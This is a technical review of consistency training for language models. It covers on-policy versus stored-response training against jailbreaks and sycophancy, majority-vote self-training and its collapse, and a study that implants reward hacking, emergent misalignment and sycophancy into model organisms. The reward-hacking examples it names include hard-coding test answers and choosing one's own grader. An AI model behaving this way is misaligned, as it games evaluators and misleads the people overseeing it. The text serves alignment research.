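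The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is another possible cause. In the jailbreak experiments it was $5\times10^{-5}$ for BCT and $5\times10^{-6}$ for OPCT. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small Llama models to match larger ones, and separately varied the learning rate, the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the responses. At a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, average performance on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5\times10^{-5}$ it fell by 11 to 14 points, whether the smaller or the larger model had written the responses.

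Piskorz and colleagues updated all the weights, whereas the OPCT experiments used LoRA, so the same learning rate may not do the same harm. OPCT also ran at $1\times10^{-4}$ on Qwen3-4B in the safety-fact test without a measurable loss. But in Shah and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, which mixed in ordinary instructions, BCT reduced gpt-oss-20b's MMLU accuracy only slightly. The collapse probably depended considerably on the particular BCT settings.

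Fu and colleagues provide a fairer test, because they used the same prompts and learning rate for on-policy training and ThinkSafe. On-policy training beat ThinkSafe by an average of 4.0 points on a combined safety score and 3.0 points on reasoning. The methods still differed in more than one way, because ThinkSafe's targets were single tokens and the on-policy targets were the teacher's full probability distributions.

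The evidence that on-policy training generalizes better is somewhat stronger. Piskorz and colleagues found that on-policy training helped models with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, whichever direction of KL they used. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared two ways of transferring safe behaviour from a teacher model, whose pre-training had emphasised safety, to an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter student. Training on the student's own responses made it more robust than training on the teacher's.

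### Comparison with other safety training

The OPCT experiments compared it only with BCT and similar supervised training, and not with reinforcement learning or DPO. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, made a broader comparison for on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is again the same model with a safety instruction. The table gives average rates of safe responses to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones and accuracy on reasoning tasks:

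| Training | Qwen3-1.7B: safe / refused / reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: safe / refused / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 83.7 / 13.4 / 60.0 | 85.4 / 8.2 / 65.7 |
| Supervised, outside responses (STAR-1) | 88.3 / 22.8 / 57.3 | 92.0 / 29.2 / 66.3 |
| Supervised, own responses (ThinkSafe) | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
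| On-policy self-distillation | 83.5 / 6.8 / 60.5 | 75.6 / 5.4 / 66.1 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

On the smaller model, plain on-policy self-distillation was no safer than reinforcement learning, and on the larger one it was clearly less safe. But models trained with it refused fewer harmless requests, so it is a reasonable compromise here.

Liu and colleagues' own version, EOPSA, addresses a weakness that OPCT may share. They had the teacher finish responses that the student had begun. The longer the unsafe beginning, the less often the teacher brought the response back to safety, so its scores are a poor guide late in a long response. With plain self-distillation on Qwen3-1.7B, raising the length limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens lowered the safety rate from 85.1% to 82.8%.

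EOPSA therefore starts with responses of 128 tokens and allows longer ones once the teacher can rescue at least 75% of them. It also trains only on tokens relevant to the decision to refuse, about 7 per response instead of 654. OPCT, by contrast, scored whole responses of up to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

### Costs and limits

OPCT is slow because the student model has to generate new responses throughout training. Its sycophancy runs took about 48 hours for three models, while BCT took 2.5 hours, including data generation. For jailbreaks, OPCT took about 16 hours and BCT took 0.3 hours, on partly different hardware. The runs were cheap, at about $50 for sycophancy, but no model had more than 30 billion parameters. The capability tests did not cover programming, long documents or ordinary conversation.

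OPCT also depends on a prompt that makes the teacher behave well. Fu and colleagues trained with three safety instructions and measured how often each one turned the frozen teacher's unsafe responses into safe ones. The rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and on each of three models, a higher rate led to a safer student.

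## Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

BCT, ACT and OPCT take their targets from a prompt on which the model is supposed to behave well. Many tasks have no such prompt. Two wordings of a question may be equally good, and several attempts at a mathematics problem all answer the same prompt. If these tasks also lack labels, training can only reward the answers for agreeing with one another. Collapse to a constant answer, which fixed targets had mostly prevented, then becomes a serious risk again.

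### Prompt consistency

In 2022, rewording a prompt could easily change a language model's answer. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to reward a model for agreeing with itself. It used T0, a 3-billion-parameter model that could attempt a new task from a written description. T0 is long obsolete, but the effects of rewarding agreement are easy to see in this experiment because agreement was the only training signal.

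The method puts each unlabelled text $x$ into several templates. One might ask whether a review is positive or negative, and another whether it is good or bad. A stop-gradient holds the model's prediction under template $r_i$ fixed, and that prediction becomes the target under template $r_j$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{r_i,r_j}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim \hat q(\cdot\mid x,r_i)}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x,r_j)\big]$$

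Here $\hat q$ is the fixed prediction. Every template is both teacher and student.

The stop-gradient did not prevent collapse. When the researchers trained all of T0's weights to the end, accuracy fell on all 11 test datasets, and on almost all of them the model gave nearly every example the same answer. They added two safeguards. LoRA limited training to about 1.7 million additional weights, and a statistic called Fleiss' kappa told them when to stop. The table shows accuracy on four of the datasets:

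| Training | RTE | HellaSwag | CB | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 27.8% | 46.4% | 69.2% |
| All weights | 59.6% | 25.7% | 8.9% | 36.5% |
| LoRA | 54.0% | 33.6% | 44.6% | 36.5% |
| All weights, stopped by kappa | 75.8% | 32.2% | 35.7% | 71.2% |
| LoRA, stopped by kappa | 75.2% | 34.2% | 47.6% | 58.3% |

With both safeguards, the method beat the original T0 on nine datasets. It raised the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter version of T0 from 34.4% to 45.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage.

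Some of the gain came from making the model more confident, not from agreement between wordings. In a control, the model learned from its own predictions for each template separately. This produced about three quarters of the full improvement on HellaSwag, raising accuracy to 32.5%, but almost no improvement on RTE.

### Detecting collapse without labels

The training loss can't reveal collapse, because a constant answer minimises it. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement between templates with the agreement expected by chance:

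$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

$\bar P$ is the share of template pairs that give the same answer to an example, averaged over examples. $\bar P_e$ is the share that would agree if each template's answers were random, in the same proportions as the model's answers overall.

Suppose 90% of pairs agree. If the model outputs "yes" and "no" equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If it outputs "yes" 95% of the time, chance agreement is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$ and kappa is slightly below zero. Zhou and colleagues kept the last version of the model before kappa began to fall steadily.

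Kappa measures agreement between templates, so it can't detect mistakes they share. On WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.46 while accuracy fell by 11 points. An earlier version from the same training run was better than the original T0, but finding it required labels. On one set of difficult inference questions, kappa fell from 0.22 to 0.15 while accuracy rose by almost four points.

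### Majority vote as the reward

Later work replaced templates with repeated attempts at the same question. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied reinforcement learning to the questions of a test, without using the answers. Each step works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
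3. Each of 32 responses gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model then votes again, so the pseudo-label can change during training.

Take a question with two possible answers and a vote among five responses. If the model is right 60% of the time, the chance of at least three correct responses is

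$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.35+0.26+0.08 \approx 0.68$$

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same sum shows that the majority is wrong 68% of the time. More responses make both outcomes more likely. With 64, the majority is right about 95% of the time for the first model and wrong about 95% of the time for the second.

Suppose three of the five responses say A and two say B. The average reward is 0.6, so each A scores 0.4 above average and each B scores 0.6 below it. Training moves the model towards A whether or not A is correct. Once all five responses say A, every reward equals the average and the question no longer affects training. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) conclude from a theoretical analysis that rewards of this kind, including rewards for confidence, all sharpen the preferences the model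 started with.

The gains were nevertheless large. This table shows accuracy before and after training on each test's own questions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

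AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions. After training, a smaller Qwen model's single responses on AMC were over 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been before training. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately would not produce this gain, so learning on some questions must have helped with others.

Part of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle level, so difficulty can't explain its low score on easy problems. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. The model may have learned mainly to finish and state its answer. On the hardest level, accuracy rose much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

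### When the vote is wrong

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial vote was right on only 37% of the AIME questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It happened because the wrong answers were widely scattered, so most of them differed from the pseudo-label and correctly got no reward, even when the pseudo-label was also wrong.

The 92% reward accuracy is not far above the roughly 87% that a program would get by never giving a reward, because only about 13% of the model's responses were right at the start. When the vote is wrong, only wrong responses earn a reward. It is more useful to compare the 37% of questions with a correct vote to the 13% of responses with a correct answer.

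*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when label-free training works as an open question. It also mentions two other possible sources of the reported gains. A model may improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, or it may have seen the test problems during pre-training.

### Collapse in longer runs

The test sets in the TTRL experiments were small, and AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward on larger training sets and measured accuracy on separate competition problems. Each training step used 16 problems with 32 responses to each.

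Qwen2.5-Math-7B's peak accuracy was roughly double its original accuracy with each of three training sets. With two of them, it matched the accuracy reached by training on correct answers. When the model trained on the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 mostly harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. By step 1,200, the model responded to every sample prompt with incoherent text and the final answer "1".

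One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the peak came around the middle of the first pass. On the easier MATH training set, the model collapsed only after more than two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

Accuracy collapsed without any earlier sign in the reward, which jumped at the same moment because a model that always answers "1" wins every vote. The KL divergence from the original model also rose sharply then, and it is a more useful signal because it requires no labels.

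He and colleagues later found the same rise and fall with every self-generated reward they tested. The timing depended mainly on the starting model. They suggest using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), one answer takes over all the problems because the problems are coupled. They share the same weights, so an update that favours "1" on one problem can also make it more likely on another, where it may then win the vote. A theory that treats each problem separately can't explain this takeover. Collapse became stronger with more training problems and with starting models whose answers were more varied. Removing a direction of change common to all problems prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

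Correcting the overall balance of answers was not enough to stabilize a neural network, because the instability moved to another shared pattern. Distribution alignment may therefore do little when a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, although it helped FixMatch when labels were scarce.

Coupling also helps explain why small test sets are less prone to collapse. On AIME's 30 questions, the model soon settled on an answer to each one, and the rewards then stopped changing the model. He and colleagues report that small datasets avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong, so avoiding collapse in this sense does not make the answers right.

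### Simple remedies

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to stop training at the peak, which they could locate with labels for 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. Another was to store all the votes from the original model before training. The stored votes gave about the same accuracy as fresh ones and kept training stable, much as BCT's stored responses prevent drift.

The third approach was to train only on the one-third of problems where the original model's vote was most decisive. This needs no labels, and the model did not collapse in three passes through the data. It resembles a confidence threshold, but the problems are chosen only once, so problems with wrong majority answers are not added as the model grows more confident during training. The rewards soon reached about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from.

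### Reworded questions and slow teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, give an example of a model partway into collapse. Asked to simplify a fraction to $m/n$ and add $m$ and $n$, the model correctly found 109/33 and the sum 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by taking the vote from a source other than the current model's responses to the same prompt.

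Their first method has another model reword each question. The model's majority answer to the original question becomes the pseudo-label for the reworded one, and vice versa. A model that agrees with itself only because of a quirk in one wording earns less reward. But a model that answers 0 to every question still earns the full reward on both versions.

The second method takes the vote from a teacher whose weights change slowly, as in Mean Teacher. The share of the teacher's old weights kept at each step rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. If the student suddenly starts answering 0, the teacher at first keeps voting for its earlier answers, so answering 0 gets no reward. The teacher must generate eight responses per question in addition to the student's eight.

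The results for Qwen3-4B-Base with two training sets were:

| Source of the reward | Trained on MATH: MATH-500 | Trained on MATH: AMC | Trained on DAPO: MATH-500 | Trained on DAPO: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 21.1% | 71.2% | 21.1% |
| Majority vote | 77.4% | 45.3% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Reworded questions | 78.8% | 46.1% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher | 78.0% | 45.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
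| Both | 78.6% | 48.8% | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Correct answers | 78.6% | 51.2% | 83.6% | 52.9% |

On MATH, the remedies made little difference to the final scores. On DAPO, training with reworded questions still collapsed, while training with the slow teacher stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions are easier to reword in varied ways. The two methods' different results on DAPO also fit how the methods work, since both votes come from the current model when training uses reworded questions.

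They credit much of the first method's benefit to exchanging votes between wordings, but their own control experiment makes this doubtful. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 89.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, after training with majority voting on the original MATH questions. Adding reworded questions without exchanging votes raised the score to 93.5%, and exchanging votes raised it only slightly more, to 93.7%. On a smaller Llama model, exchanging votes raised the MATH-500 score by two points and lowered the GSM8K score by one.

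Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO scored 88.4% on GSM8K with a frozen teacher and 94.0% with a slowly updated one, because the frozen teacher's votes could not improve as the student improved. In the earlier experiment with stored votes, fixed labels had worked almost as well as updated ones, so the benefit of updating them seems to vary with the model and data. These runs may also have been too short for the slowly updated teacher to pick up the student's lasting mistakes.

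### Better evidence for the vote

A majority vote also discards useful information. A 33-to-31 vote and a unanimous one produce the same pseudo-label, although the first is much less reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes using the whole distribution of answers.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors each problem separately. Once the correct answer loses its majority, the reward discourages it and training can eliminate it. The method tracks the share of responses that give the most common answer and how often that answer has recently changed, and intervenes on problems that seem at risk. Neither measure can identify a problem on which the model was confidently wrong from the start.

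Information from outside the vote can correct such errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, so a wrong answer can lose even if it is the most common. He et al. also tested rewards based on checking a solution, which can be much easier than finding one. Training kept improving without the usual collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary.

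### The case for self-consistency in general

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models for self-consistency much more widely. Ordinary training evaluates each response separately. A sycophantic answer can look reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares it with the answer the model gives when a user with a different opinion asks the same question.

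They define an invariance as a change $g$ to the input that should leave the output the same:

$$f(g(x)) = f(x)\quad\text{for all }x$$

To turn this into a training objective, they use a function $\phi$ that equals 0 when two responses are consistent and −1 when they are not. For sycophancy, $\phi$ compares the responses to two prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and the responses are consistent if they mean the same thing. As in the semi-supervised loss, they multiply the average of $\phi$ by a weight and add it to an ordinary objective, such as the likelihood of correct answers. They also include cases where the output should change predictably. For example, a model that learns a new fact should change its answers to questions that depend on that fact.

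Suppose a model always answers 12 when asked for 5 + 7, but answers 13 in 40% of its responses when the user suggests 13. The average of $\phi$ is −0.4. A model that always answers 13 scores 0, the best possible value, so only the ordinary objective can penalise that answer.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well on a consistency measure while being useless, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They propose combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific responses, or adding it afterwards with a penalty for moving far from the original model. They do not want perfectly consistent models, and they leave open the question of when consistency makes a model too rigid.

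This answer deals better with empty responses than with wrong ones. Ordinary training can correct a consistent mistake only if its data or rewards expose the mistake, and a penalty for moving away from the original model discourages correcting the errors that model already makes. The paper acknowledges that a model could similarly be coherent but unsafe, and says that tests for deception remain essential. It predicts that consistency between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour will make deception harder to sustain, but reports no experiment that tests this.

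One of their own examples, training a model to state accurate confidence, requires outside information. They compare the model's stated chance of being right with the share of its answers that are right. If the model claims 90% confidence and gives the same wrong answer ten times, its answers agree perfectly, and only someone who knows the correct answer can tell the claim is false.

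## What happens when the model being made consistent is misaligned

Consistency training could strengthen a fault that a model already shows on clean prompts. David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (previously titled *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*). They implanted known faults in language models, applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured each fault before and after. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually became less common, but sycophancy usually did not, and it often got worse.

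### Four implanted faults

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a known fault, so that they can test a treatment on it. Africa and Mani implanted four faults in five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each combination, which gave 100 organisms. They made eight more by implanting the same faults in two 70-billion-parameter models, with one seed for each combination.

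Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad response. Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer. A spurious correlation is an accidental pattern in the training data that a model uses as a shortcut.

| Fault | Training data | Test | Average rate at the start |
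|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of cheating, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests | 24 tasks that invite cheating, such as choosing one's own grader | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 pieces of risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 problems on greatest common divisors, where the user is right and the model agrees | Similar problems where the user is wrong | 77.6% |
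| Spurious correlation | About 2,000 restaurant reviews, where only the positive ones mention ambience | Reviews that break this pattern | 40.3% |

### Seven methods in three phases

The first phase implants the fault. In the second, the organism writes responses to new prompts, 500 of them in the paper's worked example. In the third, the researchers fine-tune the organism on those responses with LoRA and test it again. Five of the methods follow this plan and differ only in the second phase:

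- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three responses by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, one with reasoning and one in a structured format. It keeps the plain answer if at least one of the others agrees with it.
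- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its own response from 0 to 5 and trains on the response with the score in front.

The other two methods are BCT and ACT, which train on pairs of clean and wrapped prompts.

Africa and Mani define risk as the probability that a model's response shows the fault, averaged over the test prompts. A method is non-neutral for a given fault if

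$$|\text{Risk}_{\text{after}}-\text{Risk}_{\text{before}}|>\varepsilon$$

The average change passed the threshold ε, set at 5 percentage points, for four of the seven methods on reward hacking, four on sycophancy, three on emergent misalignment and two on spurious correlations.

### Results by fault

The table shows how often training reduced each fault over all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points:

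| Fault | Runs with a reduction | Average change, first five methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Reward hacking and sycophancy started at nearly the same rate, so the starting rate cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. For spurious correlations, ACT and BCT had sizeable average effects in opposite directions, so the 50% figure does not mean that training had no effect.

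The percentages in the first column cover 682 runs, although the paper's text says 602. Each is the share of runs in which the fault became less common, so a run with no change counts the same as one in which the fault became more common. This could matter for sycophancy if some organisms already agreed with nearly every wrong answer and had no room to get worse.

ACT and BCT also contribute heavily to the two favourable results, having reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs and emergent misalignment in 38 of 40. On the smaller models, the other five methods reduced reward hacking in 72 of 125 runs, which could easily be chance, and emergent misalignment in 67 of 110. They reduced sycophancy in only 30 of 124 runs, so the sycophancy result does not depend on ACT and BCT. The runs are not fully independent because several methods started from the same organism, so the paper's significance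 tests somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence.

The large effects of ACT and BCT may partly reflect lost capability. In one of the paper's tables, average MMLU accuracy is 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after each of the other methods. Guessing would give 25%. These averages may be wrong, because they don't fit the paper's breakdown by model. But if they are right, some organisms may have stopped cheating because they could no longer do the tasks. Lost capability could also raise the sycophancy rate, because the judge had to label every response as either agreeing with the user or correcting them, and could have labelled garbled responses as agreement. It explains the fall in emergent misalignment less well, since that test excluded incoherent responses.

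### Selecting the highest-scoring response

Self-confidence and diverse decoding choose the best-scoring of several responses. Africa and Mani proved when this kind of selection makes a fault more common. Let $S(Y)$ be the score of a response $Y$, let $M(Y)$ be 1 if the response is misaligned and 0 if it is not, and write

$$\eta(s)=P\big(M(Y)=1\mid S(Y)=s\big)$$

for the chance that a response with score $s$ is misaligned. Suppose the model writes $k$ independent responses to a prompt and the method keeps the one with the highest score, $Y^\star$. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, then

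$$P\big(M(Y^\star)=1\big)\;\ge\;P\big(M(Y)=1\big)$$

and the left side never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, both statements reverse. The proof rests on the fact that the best of $k$ scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selection shifts the responses towards whatever high scores go with.

Suppose high and low scores are equally likely, and 60% of high-scoring responses are misaligned but only 20% of low-scoring ones. A single response is misaligned 40% of the time. The better-scored of two responses has a high score unless both are low, so it has one with probability 3/4, and its chance of being misaligned is

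$$\tfrac34\times0.6+\tfrac14\times0.2=0.50$$

With four responses the chance is about 58%, and it approaches 60% as $k$ grows. If the two rates were swapped, choosing the better of two responses would lower the chance from 40% to 30%. If both rates were 40%, selection would leave the chance at 40%.

The proposition describes the responses that a method selects for training. It does not cover how far the trained model then learns their faults.

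### Evidence against selection as the cause

When the researchers sorted responses into ten groups by score, the misalignment rate usually varied by less than 10 points between groups. For reward hacking on the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, it ranged from 47% to 56% when responses were sorted by the ranking model's scores, so selecting by that score could have changed the rate in the training data by at most about nine points. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the best-scored responses involved less reward hacking than the worst-scored ones. As the proposition predicts, reward hacking fell on that model, by an average of 14.9 points.

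Another experiment varied the number of responses to choose from, using reward hacking on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Responses per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
| Diverse decoding | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

Using only one response leaves nothing to select, yet it gave the largest reduction for two methods and nearly the largest for the third. The size of these changes is hard to interpret because the paper reports a starting rate of 22.8% here and about 76% elsewhere for the same model and fault. The comparison within the experiment is still evidence against selection being the main cause.

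Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably a distributional shift, meaning that the training responses as a whole differ from what the organism would normally write. They define the size of this shift as the KL divergence from the training responses' distribution to the organism's own. This explanation is incomplete because KL divergence measures only the size of the shift, and a large shift could make a fault either more or less common.

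Their experiment with other models' responses also does not fit the simple idea that a bigger shift from the organism's own responses has a bigger effect. Replacing half of the training responses with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama with no implanted fault increased the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%. Replacing half with responses from the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama lowered the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%, although one would expect a larger and different model's responses to be further from the organism's own.

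### Plain self-training as a control

To separate consistency from the effects of fine-tuning in general, the researchers trained four of the models on their own responses without any scoring, filtering or revision. For each prompt the organism wrote one response, always taking the most likely next token. The average changes in percentage points were:

| Fault | Plain self-training | Average of the first five methods |
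|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +4.2 |

Plain self-training accounts for much of the average reduction in reward hacking. It is also non-neutral for reward hacking by the paper's definition, so non-neutrality is not specific to consistency training. But diverse decoding and BCT reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control, by 29 and 34 points.

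It is not obvious why self-training should reduce a fault at all. If the training responses were ordinary samples from the model, the first update would on average be zero, because for any prompt $x$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

Taking the most likely token each time makes the responses less varied than ordinary samples, which should strengthen whatever the model already does most. But reward hacking fell from its initial rate of 76%. Perhaps almost any further fine-tuning weakens a recently learned behaviour.

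Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of self-training also depends on the model. In their comparison of four consistency methods, they trained ordinary models on their own clean answers without any cue. This reduced Gemma 2 2B's tendency to follow the trained cue two thirds as much as BCT did, but it made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct follow cues more.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference in sycophancy between the control and the other methods to scoring and selection. But among the first five methods, the largest average increases came from self-refinement (7.8 points) and self-rewarding (6.0 points), neither of which involves choosing between candidate responses. Diverse decoding does involve such a choice, and with it sycophancy fell by an average of 1.7 points. In direct comparisons, only multi-view consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than the control did. The control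 was not clearly harmless either, since sycophancy fell in only 6 of its 20 runs.

A further test used a separate reward model to pick the best of several responses, a common step in training commercial models. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. Reward hacking fell in 13 runs and emergent misalignment in 15. The pattern therefore still appears, but weakly, when the model doesn't score its own responses.

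### Instruction tuning and model size

A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to act as an assistant, often including reinforcement learning from human feedback. The average effects of the first five methods on the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Fault | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
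| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 |

The paper concludes that instruction tuning strongly protects against increases in sycophancy. That may be true, but the evidence is a single pair of models. The average increase over all five smaller models was 4.2 points, so if the increase for the base Llama, one of that pair, was 19.8 points, the other four averaged only about 0.3. For these five methods, a large increase in sycophancy therefore seems mostly specific to that base model.

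Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy by other means before consistency training, and testing for faults again afterwards. They give the same advice for instruction-tuned models, because the protection may vary between training recipes.

The results changed again at 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2. Spurious correlations fell in nine, by an average of 25.5 points, and sycophancy fell in four but rose by 8.2 points on average. The paper describes these results as exploratory. The ten runs for each fault came from applying five methods to only two organisms.

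### Harmful compliance

The researchers also tested the organisms on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with an automatic grader. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed it because many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced useless answers. The score for a response is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

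where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A higher score means more useful help with a harmful request.

The organisms' average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The main text of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* correctly treats this rise as an increase in harmful compliance. A passage in the appendix mistakenly describes it as restored safety because it reverses the scale.

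The rise could reflect a recovered ability to write useful answers rather than a greater willingness to help with harmful requests, because the formula scores an incoherent answer 0, just like a refusal. Narrow training on about 20 arithmetic problems may have left an organism unable to answer other kinds of request usefully, and consistency training may have restored that ability. The organism would still be more dangerous than before. Refusal rates, and scores for the models before the faults were implanted, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

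### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens brittle ones. A model can agree with users in much the same way on any question, so making its responses consistent reinforces the habit. Cheating takes a different form on every task, so responses that cheat are less consistent with one another. Similarly, in semi-supervised learning, the classes that a model already handled well tended to gain most.

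The researchers compared how an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model responded to the same prompts. The divergence between the two models was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took varied forms, such as repeating a question to inflate a count or guessing a program's test cases.

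This measures how varied the responses are, not how stable the fault is. A model that cheats differently on every task still has a very stable tendency to cheat. The sycophancy prompts were also all about greatest common divisors, so the responses to them would probably have been more alike even without the fault. It would be better to take a single model, change the prompt or sampling procedure in the way a given method does, and count how often the fault persists.

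The other two faults do not fit the explanation well. The paper describes emergent misalignment as coherent, goal-directed misbehaviour, which should make it stable, but it fell in a larger share of runs than any other fault. Rating a review by whether it mentions ambience is a very simple and repeatable fault, but it showed no consistent increase. The paper suggests that reward hacking rose at 70 billion parameters because larger models cheat more coherently. That may be true, but the explanation came after the result. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the stability of several new faults and then predict which ones consistency training would strengthen.

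### The conflict with earlier sycophancy results

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, including Gemini. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting model. An ordinary model's response to a clean prompt is usually not sycophantic, so matching it spreads good behaviour. Their model organisms were already sycophantic, so their responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic too.

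The general point is sound, and it fits BCT's success against misbehaviour tied to a training-time prompt, since the responses without that prompt were mostly good. In *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues describe BCT as a way to carry good behaviour from one context to another that takes few resources.

Something similar may explain why BCT and ACT reduced emergent misalignment. The organisms had learned to give risky advice on prompts in which the user said they were willing to take significant risks. The clean prompts did not include that sentence, so the organisms may have given better advice on them.

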